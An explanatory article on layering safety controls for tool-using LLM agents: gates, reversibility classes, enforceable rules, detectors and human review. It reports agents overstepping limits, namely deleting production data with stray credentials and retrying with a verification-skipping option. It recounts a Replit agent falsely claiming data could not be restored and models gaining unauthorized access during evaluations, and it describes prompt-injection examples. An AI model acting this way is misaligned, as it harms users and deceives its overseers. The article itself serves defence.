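# Layered safety controls for LLM agents: fixed rules, anomaly detection and human review

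## What an LLM agent does and what can stop a harmful action

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a database, an email account or a payment system. It can change files, send messages, move money and run code, and some of these actions are hard to undo. Layered safety controls are the checks that developers place between an agent's request and its effect. The main kinds are rules in ordinary software, detectors of unusual behaviour, a second language model that allows or denies requests, and people who approve or refuse them.

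How to divide the work among fixed rules, anomaly detection and human review depends mainly on how often the agent attempts a high-stakes action, meaning one whose failure would cause serious or hard-to-undo harm. A person can read each request properly when the agent attempts two such actions a day, but at two a minute software has to decide most cases before anyone sees them.

### One step of an agent

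*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. In Anthropic's example, a user provides photos of receipts from a business trip, and the agent transcribes each one, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent has no record of, the agent may stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

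The model only requests actions. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a contract in which the model emits a structured request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. This request, called a tool call, contains an identifier, the name of a tool and an input object with the arguments, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. In a customer-service agent, the name might be "cancel_order" and the argument an order number. The order is not cancelled until a program reads those fields and acts on them.

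Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which a user asks for a fix to some failing software tests. The model first calls the shell to run the tests, and three fail. It then reads two files. Next it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally it writes a sentence of plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. This small job took five tool calls, and larger jobs chain dozens.

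Some tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's servers and usually finish before the developer's program receives any record of the call. The developer can choose whether to enable such a tool but cannot run their own check before each call.

### Before, during and after

An agent's actions pass through software as tool calls, so controls usually go just before execution. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes controls at three points for agents in regulated businesses. A gate checks the proposed action before anything runs and can prevent all of the harm. A monitor tracks the tool while it runs and can interrupt it, for instance as a bill mounts up, but part of the effect may already have happened. An auditor compares the state of the system before and after the action and can stop only the next action. Anthropic likewise warns users of Claude Code, its coding agent, that when a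 check runs after a tool call, any file changes, commands and network requests have already taken effect.

A check after an action is therefore useful only to the extent that the action can be undone. This depends on the reversibility window, the time within which a decision or an undo still prevents most of the harm. The window is long for an edit to a file under version control and almost zero for an email to a stranger.

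A control needs a small set of possible answers. *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, maps every proposed call to one of three: allow it, prompt a person, or deny it. Claude Code has a fourth, "defer", which pauses the call so that another program can collect an answer and resume later. When Claude Code's checks on a call disagree, a denial overrides every other answer. Besanson's design also includes logging, which doesn't stop an action but leaves a record for anyone investigating it later.

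Escalation means passing a decision to a person, who may not respond in time. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers of cybersecurity agents to "fail closed" if a review times out, which means treating the lack of a response as a refusal. This approach is generally called default deny.

When a control denies an action, the agent receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result and can continue the task. It typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. The other approach is often safer, but sometimes it bypasses the check. In one incident at Anthropic, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. A control therefore has to cover every way to produce the same effect. For this reason, OpenAI tells developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

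### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a feature in which a second model approves or blocks an agent's actions. It gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

In overeager action, the first item on the list, the agent understands the goal and works towards it but goes further than the user would have approved. An example occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which runs a platform for car rental companies. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) recounts it from the founder's post. A coding agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task. The company lost its production database and its backups.

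An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. For example, one user told an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent searched the list of jobs, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection is an attempt to redirect an agent by planting instructions in content it reads. For example, an agent searching an inbox might open an email containing instructions to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address, and a vulnerable model would forward them.

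The remaining source is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic (2026) later looked for misaligned behaviour in controlled simulations of models from six developers, including its own, and found it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic was evaluating the models with their cyber safeguards deliberately off, and a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. SecurityWeek reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, also during a cybersecurity evaluation. It is doubtful that any of this shows a model pursuing a goal of its own. In the break-ins, the models seem to have continued the exercise past its boundaries, which looks more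 like overeager action by models with better hacking skills. SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic's chief concern about its Mythos 5 model is reckless behaviour.

Anthropic holds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action. This is right for a gate that can already recognise the action as dangerous, but the cases differ in how many signs of danger there are to detect. An injected instruction appears in the tool's output, where a scanner can look for it before the agent acts on it. An overeager agent leaves no hostile text to scan for, and its steps look like competent problem-solving until the last one.

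### Four kinds of control

A rule is a condition that ordinary software checks, and its strength is that the same input always gets the same answer. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a script that refuses any shell command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Because the script ignores context, it also blocks harmless deletions, such as that of a temporary build folder in the documentation's own example. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) states that its checks cannot handle policies that require judging the meaning of free text. For example, a rule can cap a refund at $200, but it cannot determine whether an email promises the customer something the company never offered. A sandbox, which limits the files, networks and commands an agent can reach, also applies its limits regardless of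 context.

A detector is software that flags behaviour that is unusual or resembles known trouble, often using patterns learned from data. It can catch problems that nobody thought to write a rule about. But most unusual behaviour is harmless, so a detector sensitive enough to be useful tends to raise many false alarms. This may be why some detectors only warn. For example, Anthropic runs a detector on the content that tools return to Claude Code. When the content resembles a prompt injection, the detector lets it through but adds a warning for the agent.

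A model reviewer is a separate language model call that allows or denies a proposed action. It can compare the action with what the user asked for, something fixed rules do badly. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository, a model reviewer can infer that the request probably did not cover deleting the copies on the shared server. Besanson describes any check that needs another model call as "structurally suspect", because it slows every step and brings back the unpredictability the check was meant to limit.

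A human reviewer approves, changes or refuses a proposed action. People know things that are not in the agent's records, such as that the finance director is on leave or that a customer is about to sue. Their weakness is that they don't always pay close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Part of the reason is probably approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones.

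### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe how any of these controls performs in a given setting. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the control blocks or flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, which depends on the agent and its surroundings, not on the control.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls in a week and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. A check screens each call with the error rates that Anthropic measured for its model reviewer, a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. It stops about 8 of the 10 harmful calls and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so roughly one in six of the 48 stopped calls is harmful. That proportion changes with the base rate, even if the check's error rates stay the same. If the base rate is 0.01%, or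 one harmful call in the week, the check still stops about 40 harmless calls, and only about one in fifty stopped calls is harmful. At a base rate of 1%, about two in three are harmful.

The share of alarms that are real is *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate. When harm is rare, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first, and the false-positive rate largely determines whether people keep taking the alarms seriously.

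The base rates in this example are invented, and the miss rate is uncertain. Anthropic measured it on only 52 real overeager actions, so 17% is about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In Claude Code, a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, while a miss can let it destroy a company's database.

### Trusting rules or trusting people

Supporters of fixed rules point out that no wording can change a rule's answer. An agent under the influence of a prompt injection may produce an excellent justification for a bank transfer, but a rule that looks only at the payee and the amount will still refuse it. Rules are also faster and cost less than model-based checks. Besanson puts simple checks at microseconds to a few milliseconds, against tens of seconds for a call to a strong model, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) adds that model-based checks use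 paid tokens on every decision while rules do not. *Sapien* (2026) objects to escalation because it shifts the burden of enforcement onto the human. Its software denies calls that clearly fall outside the user's intent and returns the denial to the agent, which can then correct itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks before execution can also raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop bad database changes from which the agent could not have recovered. However, somebody has to get the rules right. *ToolGuardian* warns that determinism is not correctness, and *Sapien* relies on a language model to write the policy for each task, so this approach still requires judgment before the agent starts work.

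Those who favour human review reply that this judgment is the hard part, and that much of it cannot be made in advance. Whether "my job" meant that particular job depends on what the user wanted, and Anthropic concedes that only the user can settle some questions of preference or intent. Aquino argues that human judgment becomes more important as agents become more capable. A person who approved a payment can also explain the decision to a customer or a court and bear the consequences, which software cannot do, and the European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight. Even developers who favour automation keep some decisions for people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and Besanson's design reserves a class of cases in which control must pass to a human operator. If the operator does not answer within the reversibility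 window, the system refuses the action. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many requests a person must review, since a reviewer with time to think about each one offers something that rules lack, but may not when several hundred are in the queue.

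## Listing the agent's actions and counting the high-stakes ones

Before an agent goes live, a team can estimate how many requests a human would have to review. It lists every action the agent can take, sorts the actions by how severe and lasting a failure would be, and counts how often each occurs. It then decides how to supervise the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's capabilities and its autonomy as separate design decisions. For example, a team could let an agent with only a calculator run all day unsupervised and require one with many tools to ask before each step.

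### Making the list

The list needs each tool's permitted range of arguments as well as its name, because a payment tool with a $50 ceiling allows very different actions from the same tool with no ceiling. For each entry, the team also records which systems the call reaches, whether it reads or writes, and whose credentials it uses. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole deployment this way, including the model version and the hosting, because a product with read-only access to a test system carries a different risk from the same product with production credentials. If the agent can pass work to a second agent, the list should also include whatever the second agent may do on its behalf.

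Credentials are easy to miss when listing an agent's actions. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume using a token from an unrelated file, and a list of its official tools would probably not have included that action.

Actions are even harder to list for shells and browsers, since a tool that clicks a mouse can do nearly anything a person at the same screen could. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, found that tools for open-ended environments like these made up 14% of published agent tools but 45% of downloads. For such a tool, the team has to list the accounts the machine is logged in to and the networks and files it can reach, and using a sandbox makes that list much shorter.

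Tool makers supply some of the information. Many publish their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP has four optional hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A tool without hints is treated as the worst case on all four. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns that a tool marked read-only can still delete files, so the hints are only as trustworthy as the tool's publisher.

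Even hints given in good faith are coarse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, built a registry of 536 tools sorted by how reversible their effects are. They could compare their own labels with those implied by the hints for 481 tools, and the labels differed for 118. In 20 cases, following the hints would have let a tool run without the approval that the registry required. The registry labels are drafts made with AI help, so either label may be wrong where the two differ.

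### Sorting by severity and reversibility

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT tickets before giving them to an agent. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, on its own, and a sample of these is audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

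Waghmare and Sufi divide reversibility more finely, into five classes with a suggested default for each.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
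| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for it | Never act alone |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state is on record in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of changes often meets only the first condition. The undo also needs testing. When Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented undo for saving a code change, it worked in ordinary cases but lost the record of a merge that was still in progress.

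*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turns similar grades into a score between 0 and 1. An action with an exact inverse scores its full weight *w*. An action that can only be compensated for scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the weight of the remaining loss. With *w* = 1 and *l* = 0.2, the score is 0.8. If the inverse works only under some condition, the action scores *w* while the condition holds and 0 once it fails. Actions that permanently use something up or have any external side effect score 0. The system rejects calls that score below a threshold.

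The inventory needs separate columns for reversibility and severity, because one doesn't determine the other. A reminder sent to the wrong customer is irreversible but trivial, while an hour's outage of a hospital's booking system may be fully reversible and still do serious harm.

### How long an undo still works

The reversibility window, in effect the deadline for a useful undo, varies enormously in length between actions that look equally routine.

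The window for undoing a change to a file can last for years if the file is under version control, which is software that keeps every earlier version. The window narrows when other people build on the file. Waghmare and Sufi had a program restore a saved copy after a colleague's later edit, which erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A more careful method, which removed only the agent's change, succeeded in the four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where the edits touched the same line, it stopped without changing the file.

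Deleting a sent email does not help once an outsider has read it, but a team can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes to leave time to cancel it.

How long a bank transfer can be reversed depends on the payment network. ACH is the network for ordinary US transfers, and Nacha, which writes its rules, requires that a reversal reach the receiving bank within five banking days of settlement. The sender may reverse a transfer only for listed errors, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount. Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) says that the receiving bank does not have to process the reversal and may return it for insufficient funds. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's network for immediate transfers, the credit is final and irrevocable. An agent's payment of an invoice can therefore be partly recoverable or irreversible, depending on the one argument that selects the network.

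Being able to reverse an action also helps only if someone checks for mistakes before the deadline for reversing it. A company that checks its accounts once a month will discover most mistaken ACH payments too late to reverse them.

### One tool in two classes

A tool's name is not enough to classify an action as high-stakes. A code push, for example, uploads changes to a shared repository. If the repository is private, only colleagues see the change, and a second push can restore the earlier version. If it is public, strangers and automated scrapers can copy the code within moments. If that code contains a password, deleting it afterwards does little, and someone has to replace the password.

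A push to a private repository and a push to a public one can look identical, because the call usually gives only a nickname for the destination. The hosting service stores the setting that makes the repository public or private, so the software that classifies the call has to look it up there. If an employee later makes a private repository public, every earlier push to it becomes a disclosure.

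When a tool's effects depend on its arguments, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by its worst effect and lower the class only if the arguments match a narrow form known to be safe. Arguments that merely look harmless are not enough, because a database query that begins with "SELECT" normally only reads data but can call a function that changes it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a reversibility ratio for a whole task and treats it as fixed by the task's tools before the agent starts, but for tools like these the team would also have to know the arguments.

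### Counting the calls

Measuring how often an agent takes high-stakes actions requires data on its tool calls, because a count of its tools can be very misleading. More than a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are in class R4, but an agent may search a catalogue hundreds of times for each email it sends.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

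Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

With nearly a million calls, sampling error is negligible, so the main uncertainty is in the labels. Anthropic checked Claude's labels against internal data where it could, but privacy constraints kept it from inspecting the sampled calls by hand. Irreversible calls are so rare that if Claude had wrongly marked just 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the reported 0.8% would be mistakes. It may also have missed some irreversible calls. In Anthropic's checks, Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none,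 so the 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound. The headline figures also don't show how many of the irreversible calls had a person involved, which is probably what a designer would most like to know.

Anthropic also could not link separate API requests into sessions, so it would have missed a series of innocuous calls that together did damage. It could not tell real actions from tests either. For example, cryptocurrency trading calls received an average risk score of only 2.2 out of 10, and Anthropic doesn't know whether those trades took place. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the traffic. Code edits are mostly easy to reverse, and sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that make many small calls. The 0.8% figure is therefore probably too low for an agent whose job is to pay people or write to them.

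Nobody appears to have repeated this count on live traffic since, though newer studies measure related things. In Stein's March 2026 catalogue of 177,436 tools, tools that change something rose from 27% to 65% of usage in 16 months. Most of these support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but payment tools are growing fast. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which do not show whether or how often agents call a tool.

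In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. A policy of asking about everything in R2 or above would have paused 1,904 of the 8,761 calls in runs without an attack, or 22%. This rate is not directly comparable to 0.8%, because it includes actions that someone could compensate for and because benchmark tasks pack many consequential steps into a short run. The difference still suggests that the rate can vary widely with the agent's job and the definition of a high-stakes action.

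### A fleet of purchasing agents

Suppose a company runs a fleet of purchasing agents that together make 50,000 tool calls in an eight-hour day. They compare prices, watch stock levels, place orders and pay suppliers. If 0.8% of those calls are irreversible, the fleet takes 400 irreversible actions a day, or one every 72 seconds. The 0.8% rate comes from Anthropic and is only illustrative, and a real purchasing fleet's rate could be much higher. An inventory of the fleet's actions might look like this, with invented daily counts.

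| Action | What a mistake could do | How to undo it | Calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices and stock levels | Mislead a later step | Nothing to undo | 44,000 |
| Edit a draft order | Set a wrong quantity | Restore the draft before anyone submits it | 5,000 |
| Place an order | Buy unwanted goods | Cancel before dispatch | 580 |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Send later payments to a thief | Change them back before the next payment | 20 |
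| Email a supplier | Leak a price or make a promise | No undo | 360 |
| Pay by Fedwire | Lose the money | No undo | 40 |

The last two rows make up the 400 irreversible actions. Most of the emails confirm delivery dates, and a mistake in one requires only an apology, but an email that accepts new contract terms could cost more than any of the payments. The agent sends both kinds with the same tool. Changes to bank details are not among the 400, since anyone can re-enter the old number, but they may be the most dangerous calls in the table. The number of irreversible actions is therefore a rough estimate of the number of high-stakes ones, and it can be too high or too low.

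### Where sorting goes wrong

Some actions are harmful only in combination. Changing a supplier's bank details and paying an invoice are both routine, but a fraudster who persuades the agent to change the details and then pay the invoice collects the money. The MCP blog describes a more general pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a planted instruction to fetch private data and send it out. A tool that searches email may supply just one of the three, so its risk depends on the other tools in the session.

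Waghmare and Sufi's software is meant to allow for this. Once a session has read data, any call that could carry data out moves to R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. In the replay, this check paused all 29 attack actions that they could trace and added only nine pauses across 1,209 runs without an attack. A policy that only separated reading from writing paused 18 of the attack actions. The check caught the other 11 because it treated a web page request as a call that could send data out. Other combinations need rules about sequences of calls, and some involve no attacker. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents a stock figure, and later steps then reorder far too much or too little.

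Severity also depends on the target. Deleting a table is routine in a test database but disastrous in the production one. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, a 2025 summary of a workshop held by the US standards agency, notes that any sorting by risk depends on the conditions of deployment. Dayos counts password resets as low in severity and fully reversible, but Waghmare and Sufi put changes to credentials in R3, where the agent asks every time. Dayos's view seems reasonable for an employee locked out of a training site. But if an impostor requests a reset for someone who approves payments, the reset lets the impostor into that person's account. People also often classify the same tools differently, so each entry should include the reason for its class.

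Finally, a correct list goes out of date. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent's risk changes when its model, tools, credentials or surroundings change, and that it can outgrow its limits without anyone deciding that it should. At the payments company Stripe, they report, one agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams continuously create and modify their own agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a central registry where tools must be registered before they are used in production. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier treats an unrecognised call as R4, so calls to a new tool wait for approval until somebody classifies it. The counts need updating as well. If the purchasing fleet gains a tool for negotiating by email, its 360 emails a day could become several thousand even if the old entries stay the same.

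## Writing rules that software enforces

Once a team has listed an agent's actions, it can work out which ones software could allow or deny without a person. A rule reads the tool's name and arguments, looks up any other facts it needs in records the agent cannot edit, and allows, escalates or denies the call. A rule for the purchasing fleet's payments might look like this, with limits invented for the example.

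```
Tool: pay_supplier (supplier, amount)

Allow      if the supplier is on the approved list
           and the amount is at most $5,000
           and this month's spending plus the amount
           is at most $200,000
Escalate   if the supplier is on the approved list
           but the amount or the total is over its limit
Deny       in every other case
```

Suppose the fleet has spent $150,000 this month. An agent requests a payment of $1,800 to a paper supplier on the approved list. All three conditions for "allow" hold, so the payment goes out. Another agent requests $7,400 for the same supplier, which is over the limit, so the payment waits for human review. Then an agent tries to pay $900 to a company that isn't on the list, and the rule denies it, even if the agent has read in an email that the finance director approved the company this morning.

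The team could instead have written a prohibition, such as "deny if the supplier is on the blocked list". But if information is missing, for example because the supplier database is down, the prohibition finds no match and lets the payment through, while the approval condition fails and stops it. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, therefore prefer conditions that must hold over prohibitions when a policy requires confirmation or authorization. The team also has to decide what happens if the check itself crashes. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* let the call through to avoid blocking legitimate work, whereas those in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) refuse it. Refusing seems right for a bank transfer, since a late payment usually costs much less than a wrong one.

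### Four places for a rule

Such a rule can go in four places, listed from weakest to strongest: the agent's prompt, the code that runs the agent, the tool, and a system outside the agent's process.

A rule in the prompt is weak because it works only if the model follows it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between development and production databases. The infrastructure enforces this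 separation, so it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

Tests give very different answers about how often prompts fail to enforce a policy. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave a Claude model requests designed to make it break a policy. The model carried out forbidden calls in about 99% of episodes when it had not seen the policy and in 13–15% when the policy was in its prompt, though it then also refused about 9% of harmless requests. *Organizational Control Layer* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated sales negotiations with hostile buyers and found violations in 47 of 50 episodes without a policy and 49 of 50 with one in the prompt. A separate program that checked every proposal reduced the number to zero. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), an agent instructed not to leak secrets emailed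 top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. A plausible explanation is that a prompt mainly informs the agent of limits it could not otherwise respect, and an attacker can still persuade an informed agent to break them.

The code that runs the agent receives each tool call as data and can apply a rule regardless of how the model reasoned, which is why Besanson wants controls in that code instead of in prompts or documents. But the code can check only the calls that pass through it. An agent that runs programs may open a raw network connection, which FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, does not intercept. An agent that can edit files on its own machine may also be able to edit the rule.

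A rule inside the tool applies to every agent that uses the tool, even if the agent's developer forgot to add any checks. But it does not block other routes to the same effect, such as the stray access token that the PocketOS agent found.

The strongest place to enforce a rule is a system that the agent's process cannot change, such as the bank or the database server. A bank can refuse transfers above $5,000 no matter which program requests them, and a database server can refuse deletions from a login that lacks permission. Credentials can also stay outside the agent's process. FORGE can add a credential to a web request after approving the request, so the agent never needs to hold it. But outside systems usually have little information about the task. A bank, for example, cannot check whether anyone ordered the goods being paid for. The purchasing company might therefore set the payment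 cap at the bank and put the conditions that depend on its own orders and budget in the code that runs the agents.

### Four checks on an airline's tools

A few short rules can make a large difference when the tools don't block forbidden requests. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. An agent can cancel a booking that the policy protects, get a normal result and tell the customer that everything is fine. When GPT-4o mini, a small model, ran without any checks, 78% of its failures left the database wrong with no error from a tool.

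The researchers wrote four checks that blocked cancellations that the fare, timing or insurance did not allow, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and edits to records that the agent had not yet read. Over 250 trials, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 trials gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. Task success with a stronger model, GPT-5.2, rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result is less certain because nobody repeated the test.

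Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations. An audit found that all 161 calls it had blocked were wrong. The baggage check had blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them belonged to the correct solution. Because this check was deterministic, it repeated its mistake consistently, and the team found out only by comparing the calls it blocked with what the agent should have done.

Adding checks to tools that already enforce the policy achieves little. The benchmark's retail tools already return an error when an agent tries to cancel an order that has shipped. With extra checks, success in retail went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the noise. Palumbo and colleagues saw a similar contrast with stronger models and a much longer list of rules. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks but only from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail.

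### Permissions that change during a task

The fleet's payment rule can stay the same for months because the agents do one kind of work. A personal assistant might summarize email in one task and send it in the next, so any fixed set of permissions will be too loose for some tasks or too tight for others. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write rules for each task. A rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. It also sets a fallback for a blocked call, which can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so the agent tries something else. Prohibitions take priority over permissions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule matches.

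Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read email and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. But one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model might be fooled into proposing permission for that too.

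Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, rather than the model, to decide which changes are safe. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old policy did not. The limit on Slack posts passes this test, but the extra tools and the forwarding permission fail it and need approval, either from a person or through a setting that the user chose earlier.

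Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the content an agent reads. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. With the initial rules alone, it fell to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, but if the purchasing fleet updated its permissions after a tenth of its 50,000 daily calls, the reviewer would still get 300 approval requests a day.

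Vague tasks are a problem for this design. Yu and colleagues, whose own system competes with Progent, ran Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with an open-weight model, and attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, down from 46.5%. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks exploited two requests to pay a bill. Neither request gave the recipient's account number, so the rules could not specify it in advance and allowed the attacker's number.

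### Rules about earlier calls

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss a $7,400 invoice that an agent pays in two payments of $3,700. LeanGuard's policies can refer to all earlier calls. They can require that something happened just before, that it happened at some earlier point, or that a condition has held since a certain event, and they can track each order or customer separately. The fleet could allow a payment only if the supplier's bank details have not changed since a person last confirmed them. That would stop the fraud in which someone persuades an agent to change the details and then pay.

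Sankar and colleagues' LeanGuard also records an action as pending before the tool runs. Otherwise, two purchasing agents could both see $5,000 left in the budget and each spend $4,000 of it. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one permission covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and these checks all run without error.

The policies are programs in Lean, a language whose software can also check mathematical proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every possible history of calls, the checker gives the answer the policy's formal definition requires. The proof does not show that the policy matches what the company wants or that the records are accurate.

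On τ²-bench, agents using five Qwen models executed at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it. LeanGuard enforced the same policy that defined the forbidden calls, so the zero follows largely from the design. A language model that judged the episodes against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of them with LeanGuard, down from 9.7% without it, and some of those flags were mistaken. Task success fell only slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%, when each refusal told the agent which rule it had broken. When refusals gave no reason, success fell to 68.9%, and agents often repeated the blocked call.

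Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It cut the success rate of direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the agent instructions in the prompt instead of hiding them in content it reads, from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in the test had permission only to read data, so LeanGuard blocked legitimate changes along with harmful ones, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are more informative because the harmless ones rarely required a change. Success on those stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence for taking write access away from agents that don't need it, but the test doesn't show how well LeanGuard would protect an agent that does, such as a purchasing agent.

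### Compiling a written policy

Someone has to write these rules, and most companies' policies are in ordinary prose. NOMOS uses a language model to extract rules from the policy document in advance, then enforces them without calling a model again. Yu and colleagues had the model extract candidate rules five times, ran mechanical checks on each rule, and kept those that appeared in a majority of the attempts.

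The mechanical checks caught rules that would have made the agent useless. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first, and the model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools did not have. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules from the airline policy and 13% of those from the retail policy.

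A rule can pass these checks and still be the opposite of what the policy intended. A telecom policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues discovered the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without rules. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. A company with logs of its own agents can run the same test before turning on a rule.

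With the finished rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of hand-written rules, which makes the result more convincing than LeanGuard's figure of zero. In the airline tasks, the agent made a third as many changes as before but completed at least as many tasks, because most of the changes it stopped making had been violations.

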